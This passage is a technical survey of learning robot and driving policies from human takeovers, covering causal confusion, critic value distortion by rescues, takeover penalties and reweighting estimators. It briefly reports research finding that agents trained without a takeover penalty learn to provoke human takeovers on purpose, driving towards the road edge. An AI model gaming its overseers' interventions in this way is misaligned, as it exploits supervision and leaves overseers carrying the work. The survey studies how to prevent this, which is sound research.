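*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) identifies a version of causal confusion specific to learning from an operator's corrections. A small network learns the difference between the operator's action and the action of an existing base policy. If the operator steers 20° and the base policy proposed 5°, the label is 15°. The network also receives the base policy's action as an input, so it can reproduce that part of the label exactly by copying the input with its sign reversed. This copying is part of the exact solution to the training problem, so no amount of data removes it. Extra data therefore fixes causal confusion in the brake-light case, but not in every case where the misleading input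 is visible.

### What on-policy correction repairs

On-policy training uses the states and histories that the learner's own actions produce. In the version Ortega and colleagues propose, the agent acts, the expert then reveals what they would have done, and training makes the agent more likely to choose the expert's action. The agent therefore sees many cases where it braked on a dry road and the expert would have driven on, so it learns that its own braking is not a sign of ice.

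The procedure closely resembles DAgger but is used for a different reason. DAgger's advantage over cloning shrinks as the learner gets better at predicting the expert, but a larger network or dataset does not remove the bias from self-generated evidence unless the agent's observations reveal the hidden factor.

Recordings alone can't replace the expert here. If the agent acts differently from the recording, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Another recording that begins with the agent's action may come from a drive with a different hidden factor.

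Swamy and colleagues proved that on-policy training can eventually match the expert's average performance under two main conditions. The history must eventually reveal the hidden factor, and the expert must be able to recover from the mistakes the agent makes before then. Over a long run, the average loss per step is at most εH, where ε is the remaining mismatch with the expert and H is the cost of recovering from one mistake, like u in DAgger's bound. The corresponding bound for cloning sums the errors from the whole run, so early mistakes still raise it.

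Their experiments used simulated running robots with a target speed that only the expert could see. In one task, the learner received a signal showing whether it was running too fast or too slowly. Giving a cloned policy the last five steps of history made it perform worse on average. With the same history, DAgger's performance did not drop sharply, and it eventually predicted the expert's actions better than it did without history. These results come from only four training runs per method.

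On-policy labels can't supply information that never reaches the agent. If the driver labelled all 1,000 images in the hazard example, 95% of the labels would be "drive on". The car would no longer brake every time, but it would still incur a penalty of 0.5 per image, because each hazard is new and the history contains no sign of it.

The labels also reflect the best action for someone who can see the hazard. A driver who can see past the van has no reason to slow down and look, so no label will teach the car to do this, even if it would be the car's best action. Swamy and colleagues cite an earlier proof that interactive imitation with histories converges to the QMDP approximation, a rule that chooses actions as if all uncertainty will disappear after the next step and so assigns no value to gathering information.

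Human-gated takeovers provide only part of this correction, because an agent that brakes for ice that isn't there gets corrected only if the overseer takes over because of the needless braking.

### Recovering the hidden factor

The most direct remedy is to give the agent the missing information. A microphone would let the car detect horns and screeching tyres. If no sensor can detect the hazard, the driver could explain each takeover afterwards, so that analysts know which ones depended on something the car could not detect. The log would still not be enough to calculate the best action, because nobody ever braked without a hazard, so the harm from needless braking would have to be estimated from another source.

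Alternatively, a team could limit the overseer to the agent's camera feed. Both would then have the same inputs, as in the simplest case Zhang and colleagues describe. But neither would see the cyclist, so this is an option for simulators and low-risk tasks, not for public roads.

Sometimes the learner can work around hidden noise statistically. In the earlier example, the unnoticed gust of wind links the car's position to the driver's steering for a reason unrelated to the driver's judgement. Shao and colleagues use the history up to k steps earlier as an instrumental variable. That history helps predict the car's current position, but it is unrelated to the current gust if a gust's influence lasts less than k steps.

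Their method first learns to predict the current situation from that earlier history, and then fits the policy to the predicted situations. The policy π has to satisfy

E[aₜ − π(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0,

where aₜ is the expert's recorded action and hₜ is the history up to step t. Averaged over all cases with the same earlier history, the gusts cancel out. The history also contains clues about things that the expert could see and the learner could not.

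The training data were 40 recorded runs of 500 steps each. In a simulated ticket-pricing task, cloning did little better than random choice, with or without history, while the proposed method came closest to the expert. When the noise lasted 20 steps, the proposed method's advantage over one that ignores what the expert could see almost vanished, because history from 20 steps ago carries little information about the present.

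The method assumes that the noise is added to the expert's action. It also requires an upper limit on how long the noise lasts, which generally cannot be verified from the data. Its policy uses past actions and trains only on recordings, so the method does not remove the problem of self-generated evidence either.

Another approach is to choose the learner's inputs with a causal graph. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) simulated a four-legged robot in a maze. The expert knows which way the robot is facing, but the learner has only a compass that the wind disturbs. In the training data, the compass might point east just when the expert turns right, because an eastward gust causes both. When the wind changes, a learner that relies on the compass walks into walls. The π-backdoor criterion excludes the compass and keeps position, joint angles and speed.

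Cloning with the right inputs was not enough for long tasks, reaching 88.9% of the expert's success rate in a medium maze, 71.2% in a large one and 30.8% in a maze for a humanoid robot, where successful runs took more than 1,000 steps. Tagor and colleagues therefore combined input selection with reinforcement learning. One version gave a reward of 1 to the expert's steps and 0 to the learner's own. Their methods averaged about 90% of the expert's success rate, while methods that ignored the causal graph almost never succeeded.

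These learners practised in the simulator as well as using recordings, so they experienced their own mistakes. The method also requires someone to supply the causal graph, and it assumes that influences fade within a limited time. The researchers had added the hidden factors to the simulator, so it is unclear how well the method would work with a human driver whose reasons nobody has mapped.

### Bounds on what the hidden factor could change

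When nobody can recover the hidden factor, analysts can still ask how much it might alter their conclusions. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, calculate a range for the value of a new policy instead of a single estimate. The analyst chooses a number Γ that limits how far hidden information can shift the odds of an action:

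1/Γ ≤ odds of the action given the state and the hidden factor / odds given the state alone ≤ Γ.

With Γ = 1, the hidden factor has no influence on the action. If an overseer brakes half the time in some state and Γ is 3, the chance of braking given the hidden factor can be anywhere from 25% to 75%. The method then finds the lowest and highest policy values that are consistent with both the log and this limit.

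In a small test, the person or program generating the data chose one action 25% or 75% of the time, depending on a hidden factor, so its choices looked like coin tosses in the log. The range for Γ = 3 contained the new policy's true value of 1.5 in every version of the test. The method works only when there is a limited number of distinct states and past actions do not influence the hidden factor. Fresh gusts of wind meet the second condition, but a cyclist who is still in the road because the car failed to brake does not.

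Hidden factors that persist can do much more damage. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the actions have no effect. Each run is good (outcome 1) or bad (outcome 0) with equal probability. In this paper, Γ compares the odds of an action under two values of the hidden factor. With Γ = 4, the person generating the data chooses action A two-thirds of the time in good runs and one-third in bad ones.

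After ten choices of A in a row, a good run is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely as a bad one. An analyst who used the log to estimate the value of always choosing A would get 0.999, although the true value is 0.5. Reweighting the runs by how often each action occurs in the log would not help, because those frequencies contain no information about the hidden factor.

Namkoong and colleagues therefore derived useful bounds for cases in which hidden information affects only one decision in each run. Their main example is the first decision about antibiotics for a simulated hospital patient with sepsis, which may depend on illnesses missing from the records. They generated data with Γ = 5 and tested whether giving antibiotics at the start was better than withholding them. Their method supported the conclusion that giving them was better for values of Γ up to 5.6. A simpler bound supported it only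 up to 1.75, which was too low to settle the question.

Takeovers can easily exceed these limits, because reacting to things the agent misses is part of the overseer's job. In the ice example, the odds of braking are 9 to 1 on ice and 1 to 99 elsewhere, which gives a Γ of 891. For the driver who brakes at every hidden hazard and never otherwise, no finite Γ is large enough. Sensitivity bounds are therefore more promising where the overseer's extra information has little effect on the decision, as when the overseer sees an object slightly better than the robot's camera does.

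## How human rescues distort the agent's value estimates

The agent can learn wrong value estimates from a log even when it has the same observations as the overseer. If the overseer usually rescues the task after a mistake, the log contains many mistakes that end in success. A critic trained on those outcomes will rate the mistakes as nearly harmless.

Suppose an agent working alone completes its task 90% of the time after a good action and 20% of the time after a bad one. An overseer takes over after 90% of the bad actions and succeeds in 95% of those cases. In the other 10%, the agent carries on alone. The share of bad actions that end in success is then

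0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 20% = 87.5%.

The overseer leaves good actions alone, so their success rate stays at 90%, and the gap between the two actions shrinks from 70 points to 2.5. A few runs would reveal a 70-point gap, but it takes about 1,300 runs with each action for a 2.5-point gap to reach twice its standard error.

More diligent supervision makes the distortion worse. If the overseer takes over after more than about 93% of bad actions, the bad action looks better than the good one, because the overseer completes the task more reliably than the agent.

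A discount factor restores part of the gap, because rescues take time. With γ = 0.98 and a rescue that adds 20 steps, a rescued success is worth 67% as much as one without the delay, and the logged value of the bad action falls to about 0.59. But this correction depends on how fast the overseer works, and a quick rescue still hides a serious mistake.

### Value with and without the overseer

The bad action has a value of 87.5% with the overseer present and 20% without. Both figures are correct, but the logged outcomes estimate the value with the overseer, because the human and the agent produced them together.

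This is the right target if the overseer will stay. For example, a company that runs delivery robots with remote operators needs to know how many deliveries the robots and operators will complete together, but it also has to count the operators' time. If each takeover counts as a loss of 0.3 of a successful delivery, the bad action is worth 0.875 − 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.605, well below the good action's 0.9.

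The value estimate should exclude the overseer's help if the agent will eventually work alone, or if an automatic gate uses the estimate to decide when to call for help. Suppose the gate calls when the chance of success falls below 50%. After the bad action, the agent has a 20% chance of succeeding alone, so the gate should call. If the gate instead used the 87.5% figure, which includes the overseer's help, it would not call and the overseer would not step in.

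An agent can also learn to depend on rescues. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, trained simulated cars without rewards, using values built from human takeovers. They warned that these values belong to the mixture of human and agent, so an agent that maximises them may provoke takeovers on purpose. To prevent this, they charged the agent a cost at the first step of each takeover. The cost is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the agent's action and the human's, so it is 0 if the two point the same way and 2 if they are opposite. They then tested the trained cars without a human:

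| Cost of a takeover | Success alone |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Always 1 | 0% |
| Based on the difference between the actions | 83% |

When takeovers carried no penalty, the car drove straight towards the edge of the road, where a human would have taken over during training. With a constant penalty, it never left the starting point. Li and colleagues attribute this second failure to late takeovers, because a constant penalty can punish an action that was already correct. They ran each of the two failed versions only once. The *HAIM-DRL* paper (2024), which presents a later driving method, reports that the car also drove to the boundary when takeovers carried no penalty, with a 2% success rate.

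### Whole-episode returns and one-step updates

How much a rescue distorts the critic's estimates depends on how the critic learns. The simplest method trains the critic to predict the return recorded from each step to the end of the episode. The human's success then counts towards every earlier step, including the mistake, so the critic assigns the bad action the 87.5% value.

A one-step update looks only at the next reward and the next state, and fills in the rest from the critic's own estimate:

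Q(s, a) ← r + γ · Q(s′, a′), with a′ drawn from the agent's policy.

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses this update in HIL-SERL, a system for training robot arms. Because a′ is the agent's own next action, the update should not depend on what the human did next, and should estimate the value the agent would get without the overseer.

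Whether the update values a bad action correctly depends on the data. In an example with 1,000 bad actions, the human acts next in 900 cases and the agent in the other 100, 20 of which end in success. A lookup table records a success rate of 95% for the human's next action and 20% for the agent's. The update uses the agent's entry, so it correctly rates the bad action at 20%. But if the human takes over every time, the log contains no examples of the agent's next action. A neural network then has to estimate that action's value from similar cases, and the only action in its training data for that state is the human's successful one.

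One-step updates of state values lack this protection because the rule V(s) ← r + γ · V(s′) contains no action. If the human steered the robot from s to s′, the rescue raises the value of s just as it would with whole-episode returns.

The correct value of the bad action also changes during training. Once the agent has learned to recover as the human did, the bad action will usually lead to success. An estimate that includes rescues may therefore be too high at first and roughly right later. A one-step update can follow the agent's improvement because it uses the agent's current policy.

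### Short corrections and long takeovers

Luo and colleagues advise HIL-SERL operators against repeatedly making long takeovers that end in success. They warn that this causes the critic to overestimate values, especially early on, and can make training unstable. They also observed faster improvement when operators made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore. The advice comes from their experience with the system, and they report no experiment that varied takeover length.

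The one-step update suggests a reason to return control to the agent after a short correction. If a person takes over 40 steps before the end and finishes the task, the log has no example of the agent acting in any of those states. If the person corrects the robot for five steps and returns control, the other 35 steps show whether the agent can finish. For imitation, Hu and colleagues ended the episode as soon as the takeover was over. That rule would remove this evidence from a critic's training data.

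HIL-SERL gives the human's steps extra weight in training. It stores them in both of its replay buffers, one for demonstrations and one for the robot's experience, but stores the agent's own steps only in the second. Half of each training batch comes from each buffer.

Li and colleagues compared styles of intervention in the driving simulator. A car whose supervisor took over rarely but for long stretches succeeded in 39.7% of tests, compared with 83% for frequent, short takeovers. The result is consistent with the HIL-SERL advice, but it comes from one run, and long takeovers also gave their method fewer cost signals to learn from.

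### Systems that accept the mixture's values

Some successful systems use whole-episode returns with the rescues included. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble boxes. Their method, RECAP, fits its critic to returns from all the data, including demonstrations and human corrections. They acknowledge that a critic of the agent's own policy would be better in principle, but found their critic simple and very reliable. On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled successful runs per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) uses the same kind of critic for humanoid robots in shops.

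Several features of RECAP probably limit this distortion. Every step has a reward of −1, so a slow rescue lowers the value of the mistake before it. Some episodes ran without an overseer, so they show what the robot does alone. The method also labels every human correction as a good action, whatever the critic's estimate, so the robot can learn the recovery even if the critic underestimates how bad the mistake was.

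Wang and Wang (2026), in *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning*, deliberately include rescues in their value estimates. They argue that one-step updates make too little use of the human's success. Their critic scores the policy's proposed action and a logged action in the same state, and the policy then imitates whichever scores higher. The critic therefore only needs to rank the two actions correctly. If the good action scores 90% and the bad one 87.5%, the policy still imitates the good one, although noise could easily reverse so small a gap. If the overseer rescued 95% of bad actions, the bad action would score higher and the policy would imitate it instead.

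On a real USB-plugging task, Wang and Wang's best version reached 99% success in 30 minutes, while HIL-SERL took about five hours to reach 100%. Luo and colleagues, who developed HIL-SERL, needed 2.5 hours on their own USB task. The two methods differ in their critics, policy training rules and action sequence lengths, so it is not yet clear how much the rescued returns contributed. Wang and Wang plan to test whole-episode critics against one-step critics.

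### Crediting only the steps after the last takeover

Fang and colleagues' method, HABC, uses the log's record of who was in control to assign credit for an episode's outcome. Only the steps the agent took after the last takeover get credit, or the whole episode if nobody took over. HABC excludes the agent's steps before a takeover because they led to it, and the human's steps because the agent did not choose them. The agent still learns to imitate the human's steps.

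The critic has two outputs. Viability, p, is the chance of success, learned from the credited steps. Efficiency is the number of steps left until success, learned from successful stretches, including the human's. Each of the agent's credited steps in a successful episode then gets a training weight of

g = 1 + tanh[(1 − p) · Aᵥ + p · Aₑ].

Aᵥ is the change in the log-odds of success, and Aₑ is the number of steps gained or lost relative to the expected pace. The weight depends mostly on viability when success is doubtful and mostly on speed when success is likely.

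Suppose the agent takes the bad action from the opening example and happens to recover without help or delay. With correct values, the action lowers its estimated chance of success from 90% to 20%, and g is 0.66. With values distorted by rescues, the estimate falls only to 87.5%, and g is 0.97, so the agent would imitate its mistake at almost full weight.

The success rates over 50 trials per task were:

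| | Pencil pouch | Paper bag | Snack bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 36% | 44% | 12% |
| HABC, first stage | 60% | 78% | 22% |
| Best result after more rounds | 92% | 88% | 38% |

In the first stage, HABC beat every method with the same training budget. A version without the efficiency output also beat every method outside the HABC family, and adding that output shortened successful runs by 55, 162 and 32 frames on the three tasks. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the credit rule, because the closest method without it also used a single critic and discarded low-scoring steps instead of giving them less weight. Either difference could explain HABC's lead.

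The credit rule can also bias the estimate. Operators rescued only about half of the failing attempts, so 100 attempts at the pencil pouch with the starting policy would contain 36 successes, 32 rescues and 32 unassisted failures. Counting rescues as successes gives a success rate of 68%. HABC assigns no outcome to the agent's steps in rescued attempts, which leaves 36 successes in 68 attempts, or 53%. Both figures are higher than the agent's true rate of 36%. If the operators had chosen which half to rescue at random, counting each unassisted failure twice would give the true rate.

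### Charging for the rescue

Another way to offset a rescue is to keep the outcome but subtract a penalty from the agent's steps just before the takeover. In the opening example, a penalty λ for each takeover corrects the value of the bad action if

0.875 − 0.9λ = 0.20,

so λ is 0.75. This is exactly the difference between the overseer's success rate after a takeover (95%) and the agent's (20%). The right penalty therefore depends on how the agent would have done alone, which is what the critic was supposed to find out. For a milder mistake, from which the agent would recover 80% of the time, the right penalty is 0.15. Charging 0.75 would lower that action's value to 26%.

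*Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) penalizes the steps leading up to a takeover, with a penalty that shrinks for earlier steps. The penalty is λ for the last step before the takeover, λρ for the step before that, and so on for a fixed number of steps, where ρ is at most 1. Only the first few takeovers in an episode incur penalties, so that the total does not outweigh the reward for success. In the paper's tests on a real robot, the penalty made training substantially more efficient, but learning directly from the human's corrections mattered more for success.

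*How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) warns against putting takeover penalties into the reward. Each update passes the penalty back to earlier steps, which makes it hard to separate the overseer's objections from the value of the task. The paper's method predicts takeovers separately and uses the prediction only when updating the policy.

### Lowering the values before a takeover

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, correct the critic's targets and leave the reward unchanged. Their method, PACT, works on episodes that succeeded after a takeover:

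1. A small network, trained on 20 demonstrations, estimates how much of the task is complete at each step.
2. If estimated progress drops by more than 0.045 within four steps before a takeover, PACT marks the start of a bad stretch. The stretch ends when progress has begun to rise steadily again, or at the takeover.
3. At the takeover, PACT compares the critic's values for the agent's action and the human's. If the agent's is higher, the difference is the correction.
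4. PACT subtracts the full correction at the end of the bad stretch and much less near its start.

If the critic rates the agent's action at 0.80 and the human's at 0.70, the correction is 0.10. PACT subtracts 0.10 from the target at the end of the stretch, about 0.02 halfway through, and 0.005 at the start. PACT makes a correction only when the critic rates the agent's action above the human's. If the critic rates the agent's action at 0.90 and the human's at 0.95, PACT subtracts nothing, even if the true value of the agent's action is 0.20.

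Across five real-robot tasks, average success was 82.5% with PACT and 58.0% with HIL-SERL, and the share of human control fell from 47.1% to 32.3%. On a block-insertion task, PACT reached 90% success after 30 minutes, compared with 60% without the critic correction and 80% without the separate term training the policy to prefer the human's actions. This comparison is more direct evidence than HABC offers that correcting the values before a takeover helps, but it comes from a single task.

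Liu and colleagues also compared the critics' values on the bad stretches with the logged returns. HIL-SERL's values were higher than the returns on all five tasks, by 0.019 to 0.114, so a one-step critic can overestimate in practice. PACT's were lower, by 0.042 to 0.152. But the logged returns come from successful episodes and include the rescue, so a critic that matched them perfectly could still greatly overestimate what the agent can do alone. PACT's lower values may be closer to the truth. A direct test would let the agent continue from the same states without help, which is easiest in a simulator.

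### Anchoring values to successful human actions

Values can be too low as well as too high. A critic that has seen few successes may undervalue correct early steps of a long task. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ReF-HIL* that PACT leaves this problem unsolved, because it can rank the human's action above the agent's while undervaluing both. They also object that Max-Q gives mistakes credit for the rescues that follow them.

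ReF-HIL trains a second critic, mainly on successful human demonstrations and takeovers, along with a policy that proposes a human-like reference action in each state. It uses them to adjust the main critic in three ways:

- If the main critic values the reference action below the second critic's estimate, training raises it. There is no penalty for a higher value.
- For up to ten of the agent's steps before each takeover, training pushes the value of the agent's action below that of the reference action, by a margin equal to the cost of one step.
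- If the human marks a state as unrecoverable, both critics learn the value of failing from there, which is the discounted cost of all the remaining steps.

PACT's comparison can leave the level of the value estimates wrong, and the last adjustment corrects it only in states the human has marked. A second component discourages the policy from taking actions that differ greatly from the human's.

On five real-robot tasks, ReF-HIL reached final success rates of 91.7% to 100%, while HIL-SERL reached at most 16.7% with the same demonstrations and update schedule. HIL-SERL's paper reports 100% on nearly all of its tasks, usually after one to 2.5 hours, so the comparison mainly concerns early learning in this setup. Removing ReF-HIL's value adjustments reduced success on every task, with the largest drop, from 95.0% to 46.7%, on routing a two-branched cable. The team removed all the adjustments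 at once, so it is unclear whether raising the human's values or lowering the agent's mattered more.

Luo and colleagues also checked the critics on one successful cable-routing run by the trained robot. After five minutes of training, the estimates from the critic without the adjustments differed from the recorded return by 0.648 on average, mostly because they were too low, while the full method's estimates differed by 0.136. But the run came from late in training, and a robot with five minutes' practice probably could not have completed it, so part of the apparent underestimate may have correctly reflected the robot's ability at the time.

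### When human data lowers the estimates

Evidence from *ROVE* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, seems to point the other way. The team trained one critic with videos of people doing the task and another without them. On a recording of a robot cleaning a whiteboard, the critic trained without the videos overestimated the value of states in which the robot had erased only part of the writing. The critic trained with the videos gave these states lower values, which matched the robot's progress better.

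Human success therefore does not always inflate a critic's values. However, the comparison covers a single recording, and one critic lacked the videos rather than takeovers on the robot. ROVE's values count the steps still needed for success. The videos include recoveries from unfinished states, so the critic can learn from them how much work a half-erased board still requires. This reduces errors caused by missing examples, whereas a rescue distorts the value of an action that is already in the log.

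ROVE uses a penalty to keep rescues from inflating its value estimates. When operators take over a humanoid, they often hesitate or pull the hands back while they adapt to the robot's posture. ROVE deducts 1 for every step and another 500 at the end of this adjustment period. A state 30 steps before that point, with 100 more steps to completion afterwards, is therefore worth about −630 instead of −130, even though the human eventually succeeds.

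The position of the penalty may matter. With all other settings equal, the robot erased the marks in 65% of trials when the penalty came after the adjustment period and 50% when it came at the start of the takeover. Each condition had 20 trials, so the difference is three successes. The team suggests that an early penalty lets the operator's hesitant movements count as part of the recovery.

ROVE's critic also gives more weight to the better outcomes in its data, so it estimates something closer to what the best behaviour in the log could achieve from a given state, not the agent's value alone or the average with an overseer. This suits a robot that is about to learn the human's recoveries, but it would be too optimistic for deciding whether the robot can safely work alone today.

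## Reweighting takeover data by the chance of intervention

A log of takeovers overrepresents the kinds of errors that overseers usually catch and underrepresents the kinds they usually miss. If analysts know how often overseers catch each kind, they can correct for this by giving more weight to the rarely caught errors.

### Inverse-probability weighting

Suppose the overseer stops an error in situation x with probability q(x). Let S be 1 for an error that the overseer stops and 0 for one that passes. The average of S/q(x) is then q(x) × 1/q(x) = 1, so every error counts once on average, including those missing from the log. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. In the two-zone example it gives:

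| | Mid-road | Near the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the log | 1.8 | 36 |
| Chance that the overseer stops an error | 10% | 90% |
| Weight | 10 | 1.11 |
| Weighted errors | 18 | 40 |

The weighted totals match the errors that the car made, but a learner may need a fair sample of all its driving, not only its errors. To produce that sample, each takeover is weighted by one over the chance of a takeover at any step in its zone. That chance is 0.2% in mid-road and 36% near the edge, so the weights are 500 and 2.8, and the same takeovers now represent 900 steps in mid-road and 100 near the edge. The policy that could learn only one steering angle learned 19° from the raw takeovers. It would learn about 14° with the earlier weights and 2°, the correct compromise, with the new ones. Using the new weights assumes that the overseer's corrections also suit the steps at which nobody took over.

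The weighted estimates are right on average, but an estimate from a single log can be far off. If the car makes exactly 18 errors in mid-road, the estimated number of errors has a standard deviation of about 13, compared with about 2 for 40 errors near the edge. If a log contains no mid-road takeovers, the estimate for mid-road errors is zero, whatever the weight.

### What the weights assume

The method needs three things:

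- **A known probability.** Analysts know the chance of a takeover in each situation, or have a good model of it.
- **Overlap.** That chance is never zero for the cases of interest.
- **No hidden factor.** Among cases that look the same in the log, takeovers do not depend on anything else that affects the outcome.

With human overseers, the probability of intervention is unknown, and mistakes in estimating it matter most where it is small. If analysts put the mid-road catch rate at 5% instead of 10%, they estimate 36 errors instead of 18. Near the edge, a rate of 95% instead of 90% lowers the estimate only from 40 to 38.

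Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, propose estimating the probability of intervention at each time step of a repeated task by dividing the number of overrides at that step by the number of episodes in which the automation was in control and had not asked to hand over. This rate can change during the task but does not depend on the state, and they leave state-dependent rates to future work. In the two-zone example, a rate that ignores the zone would give every takeover the same weight, so 95% of the weighted sample would still come from near the edge. They tested their control-switching method only on a simulated human, whose override rates they had set by hand.

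The weights may need to depend on recent history as well as the current state, because Teegavarapu and colleagues found that takeovers depend on recent progress. Their fitted model would not supply usable weights because it predicts far more takeovers than people made, although a model this poorly calibrated can still rank learning algorithms correctly. When the robot is doing well, ten uninterrupted steps would get a weight of about 114 under the model, compared with 2.4 at the average human rate.

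If an overseer never reacts to some kind of error, overlap fails, and no weight can restore the errors missing from the log. Weights based on the image also don't help if the driver takes over for hazards the camera misses. In the earlier example, the reweighted estimate of the penalty for driving on would still be zero instead of 0.5 per image.

### How the agent would do alone

Reweighting can also help estimate how an agent would perform without its overseer. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) describes the general problem, off-policy evaluation, as estimating the outcome of one policy from data that another policy generated. Here the agent and overseer generate the data together, and the policy being evaluated is the agent's alone.

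A run without takeovers is one that the agent could have produced alone. Its probability under supervision is its probability without an overseer, multiplied by the chance that nobody interrupted at any step. Dividing by that chance gives the estimate

V = (1/n) Σ Uᵢ Rᵢ / ∏ₜ [1 − g(hᵢₜ, aᵢₜ)],

where n is the number of runs, Rᵢ is the outcome of run i, and Uᵢ is 1 if nobody took over and 0 otherwise. The chance of a takeover, g, can depend on the history h and the agent's proposed action a. This is importance sampling applied to whole sequences, with each uninterrupted step contributing a factor of 1/(1 − g).

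The product of these factors grows quickly with the length of the run. If the chance of a takeover is 5% at every step, only about 0.6% of 100-step runs (0.95¹⁰⁰) are uninterrupted, and each gets a weight of about 169. For 200 steps, the weight is about 28,500. Among 1,000 supervised runs of 100 steps, only about six are uninterrupted and therefore usable. If the agent alone would succeed half the time, the estimated success rate has a standard error of 29 percentage points, about as precise as an estimate from three test runs without an overseer. The estimate can also exceed 100%, since six successes would put it at 101%.

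Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs keeps the estimate from exceeding 100% but introduces a small bias. In this example all the weights are equal, so the result is the success rate of the six uninterrupted runs. No correction was needed here, because the overseer interrupted every step with the same probability and so did not favor some runs over others.

Weights matter when some runs are more likely to attract a takeover than others. Suppose half the runs are easy, with a 1% chance of a takeover per step, and half are hard, with a 5% chance. The agent alone would succeed in 90% of the easy runs and 50% of the hard ones, or 70% overall. From 1,000 runs, about 183 easy ones and three hard ones finish without a takeover. The methods then give these results on average:

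| Method | Estimated success alone |
|---|---|
| Average of the uninterrupted runs | 89% |
| Every run with a takeover counted as a failure | 17% |
| Inverse-probability weighting | 70% |

Some robotics teams use the rule in the middle row. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* counts an episode as a success only if the robot finished without any help, and Zhang and colleagues did the same in their tests on real robots. Gao and colleagues classify an episode as assisted even if the robot completed the last part by itself. The rule stops teams from crediting the robot with the human's work. The resulting success rate is a lower limit on what the robot can do alone, and a loose one when takeovers are common.

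### Reducing the variance

In the weighted estimate above, the three hard runs carry about half the weight. About one log in twenty contains no uninterrupted hard run.

A common remedy is clipping, which sets a maximum weight. With a cap of 20, the hard runs count for about 59 instead of 500. The estimate becomes much steadier, but dividing by the sum of the clipped weights gives about 86%, most of the way back to the uncorrected 89%. This happens because the cap reduces the weight only of runs of the kind the overseer usually interrupts.

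Per-decision weights reduce the variance without this bias. A takeover at step 60 can't affect a reward at step 10, so the weight on the reward at step 10 includes only the first ten factors. With a 5% chance of a takeover per step, that weight is 1.67, and 60% of runs contribute to the estimate of that reward. This helps when rewards arrive throughout a task, for example for each metre of safe driving. If the only reward is for success at the end, the weights are the same as before.

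Analysts can also use some of the human's steps. In general, a step's weight is the probability that the agent alone would choose the executed action, divided by the probability that the agent and overseer together would produce it. In the first example of the mixture formula, the car steered left 92% of the time but would have done so 20% of the time alone. A left turn therefore gets a weight of 0.2/0.92 = 0.22, whether the agent or the human made it, and driving straight gets 0.8/0.08 = 10. Calculating these weights requires a model of the human's actions as well as the gate. Including the human's steps also adds little when the human takes actions the agent would almost never choose, which is often the purpose of a takeover.

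Medical statisticians face a similar problem, called censoring, when patients leave a study before their outcomes are known. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes Under Censoring* (2026) addresses censoring in off-policy evaluation and tests its estimators with 10% to 50% of outcomes censored. In the 100-step example, by contrast, takeovers censor 99.4% of the runs.

### When the overseer always steps in

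If the overseer always takes over in some state, 1 − g is zero and the weight would be infinite. This is easy to overlook because no uninterrupted run in the log passes through that state, so the infinite weight never appears. Suppose the overseer interrupts every hard run in the example. Dividing the weighted successes by the number of runs then gives a success rate of 45%, while dividing them by the sum of the weights gives 90%. The data alone shows only that the true rate is between 45% and 95%.

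*Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) notes that inverse-probability estimates are biased when human experts always choose the same action in some cases. For problems with two actions and two outcomes, it proposes filling the gap with extra data based on the experts' consistent decisions. With takeovers, this would probably mean assuming that the agent would have failed wherever every overseer steps in. That may be reasonable at a cliff edge, but whether the agent would have failed is what the analysis is meant to find out.

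Consistent overseers make this problem worse, although they are easier to learn from in other ways. Under EIL's rule, the log contains no cases of the robot continuing alone outside the good-enough region. Under RLIF's rule, a bad action has a 5% chance of going uninterrupted, so each one that does multiplies the weight by 20.

Teams can create overlap on purpose. In *UniIntervene++*, an automatic system chooses between the robot's own policy and two forms of assistance, but at intervals it makes the robot act without assistance for a stretch. The robot passes if it advances far enough along a demonstrated path without straying too far from it. The stretches get longer after several passes in a row and shorter after a safety failure. A human can still end a stretch early, so the outcomes of dangerous cases are still only partly observed.

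A simpler option is to test the agent separately. *Training in Deployment* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) evaluated each robot policy in 20 runs without takeovers. Where such runs are safe, 20 of them are far more informative than 1,000 reweighted runs like those above. Reweighting is most useful where takeovers are rare or tasks are short.

### Heckman's selection model

In the 1970s, the economist James Heckman proposed a correction that allows for a hidden factor. It uses one equation for the outcome and one for whether the outcome enters the sample:

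y = xβ + ε, observed only if zγ + u > 0.

For takeovers, y could be the car's distance from the wall ten steps later if nobody intervenes. Analysts see it only when the overseer leaves the car alone. The recorded features x predict the distance, the features z predict the overseer's decision, and the noise terms ε and u may be correlated. If the overseer can see that the car is about to straighten up, both are high. Assuming that ε and u are jointly normal,

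E[y | x, z, observed] = xβ + ρσ · φ(zγ)/Φ(zγ).

Here ρ is the correlation between the two noise terms, σ is the standard deviation of ε, Φ is the same function as in MILE's formula, and φ is its density. The last term is the selection bias. With ρ = 0.5 and σ = 20 cm, the recorded distances are on average 2 cm too long where the overseer leaves the car alone 90% of the time, 8 cm too long at 50%, and 18 cm too long at 10%.

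To remove the bias, an analyst fits a probit model of the overseer's decision to all the cases, including those with takeovers. The analyst then calculates φ/Φ for each observed case and adds it to the regression for y as a variable.

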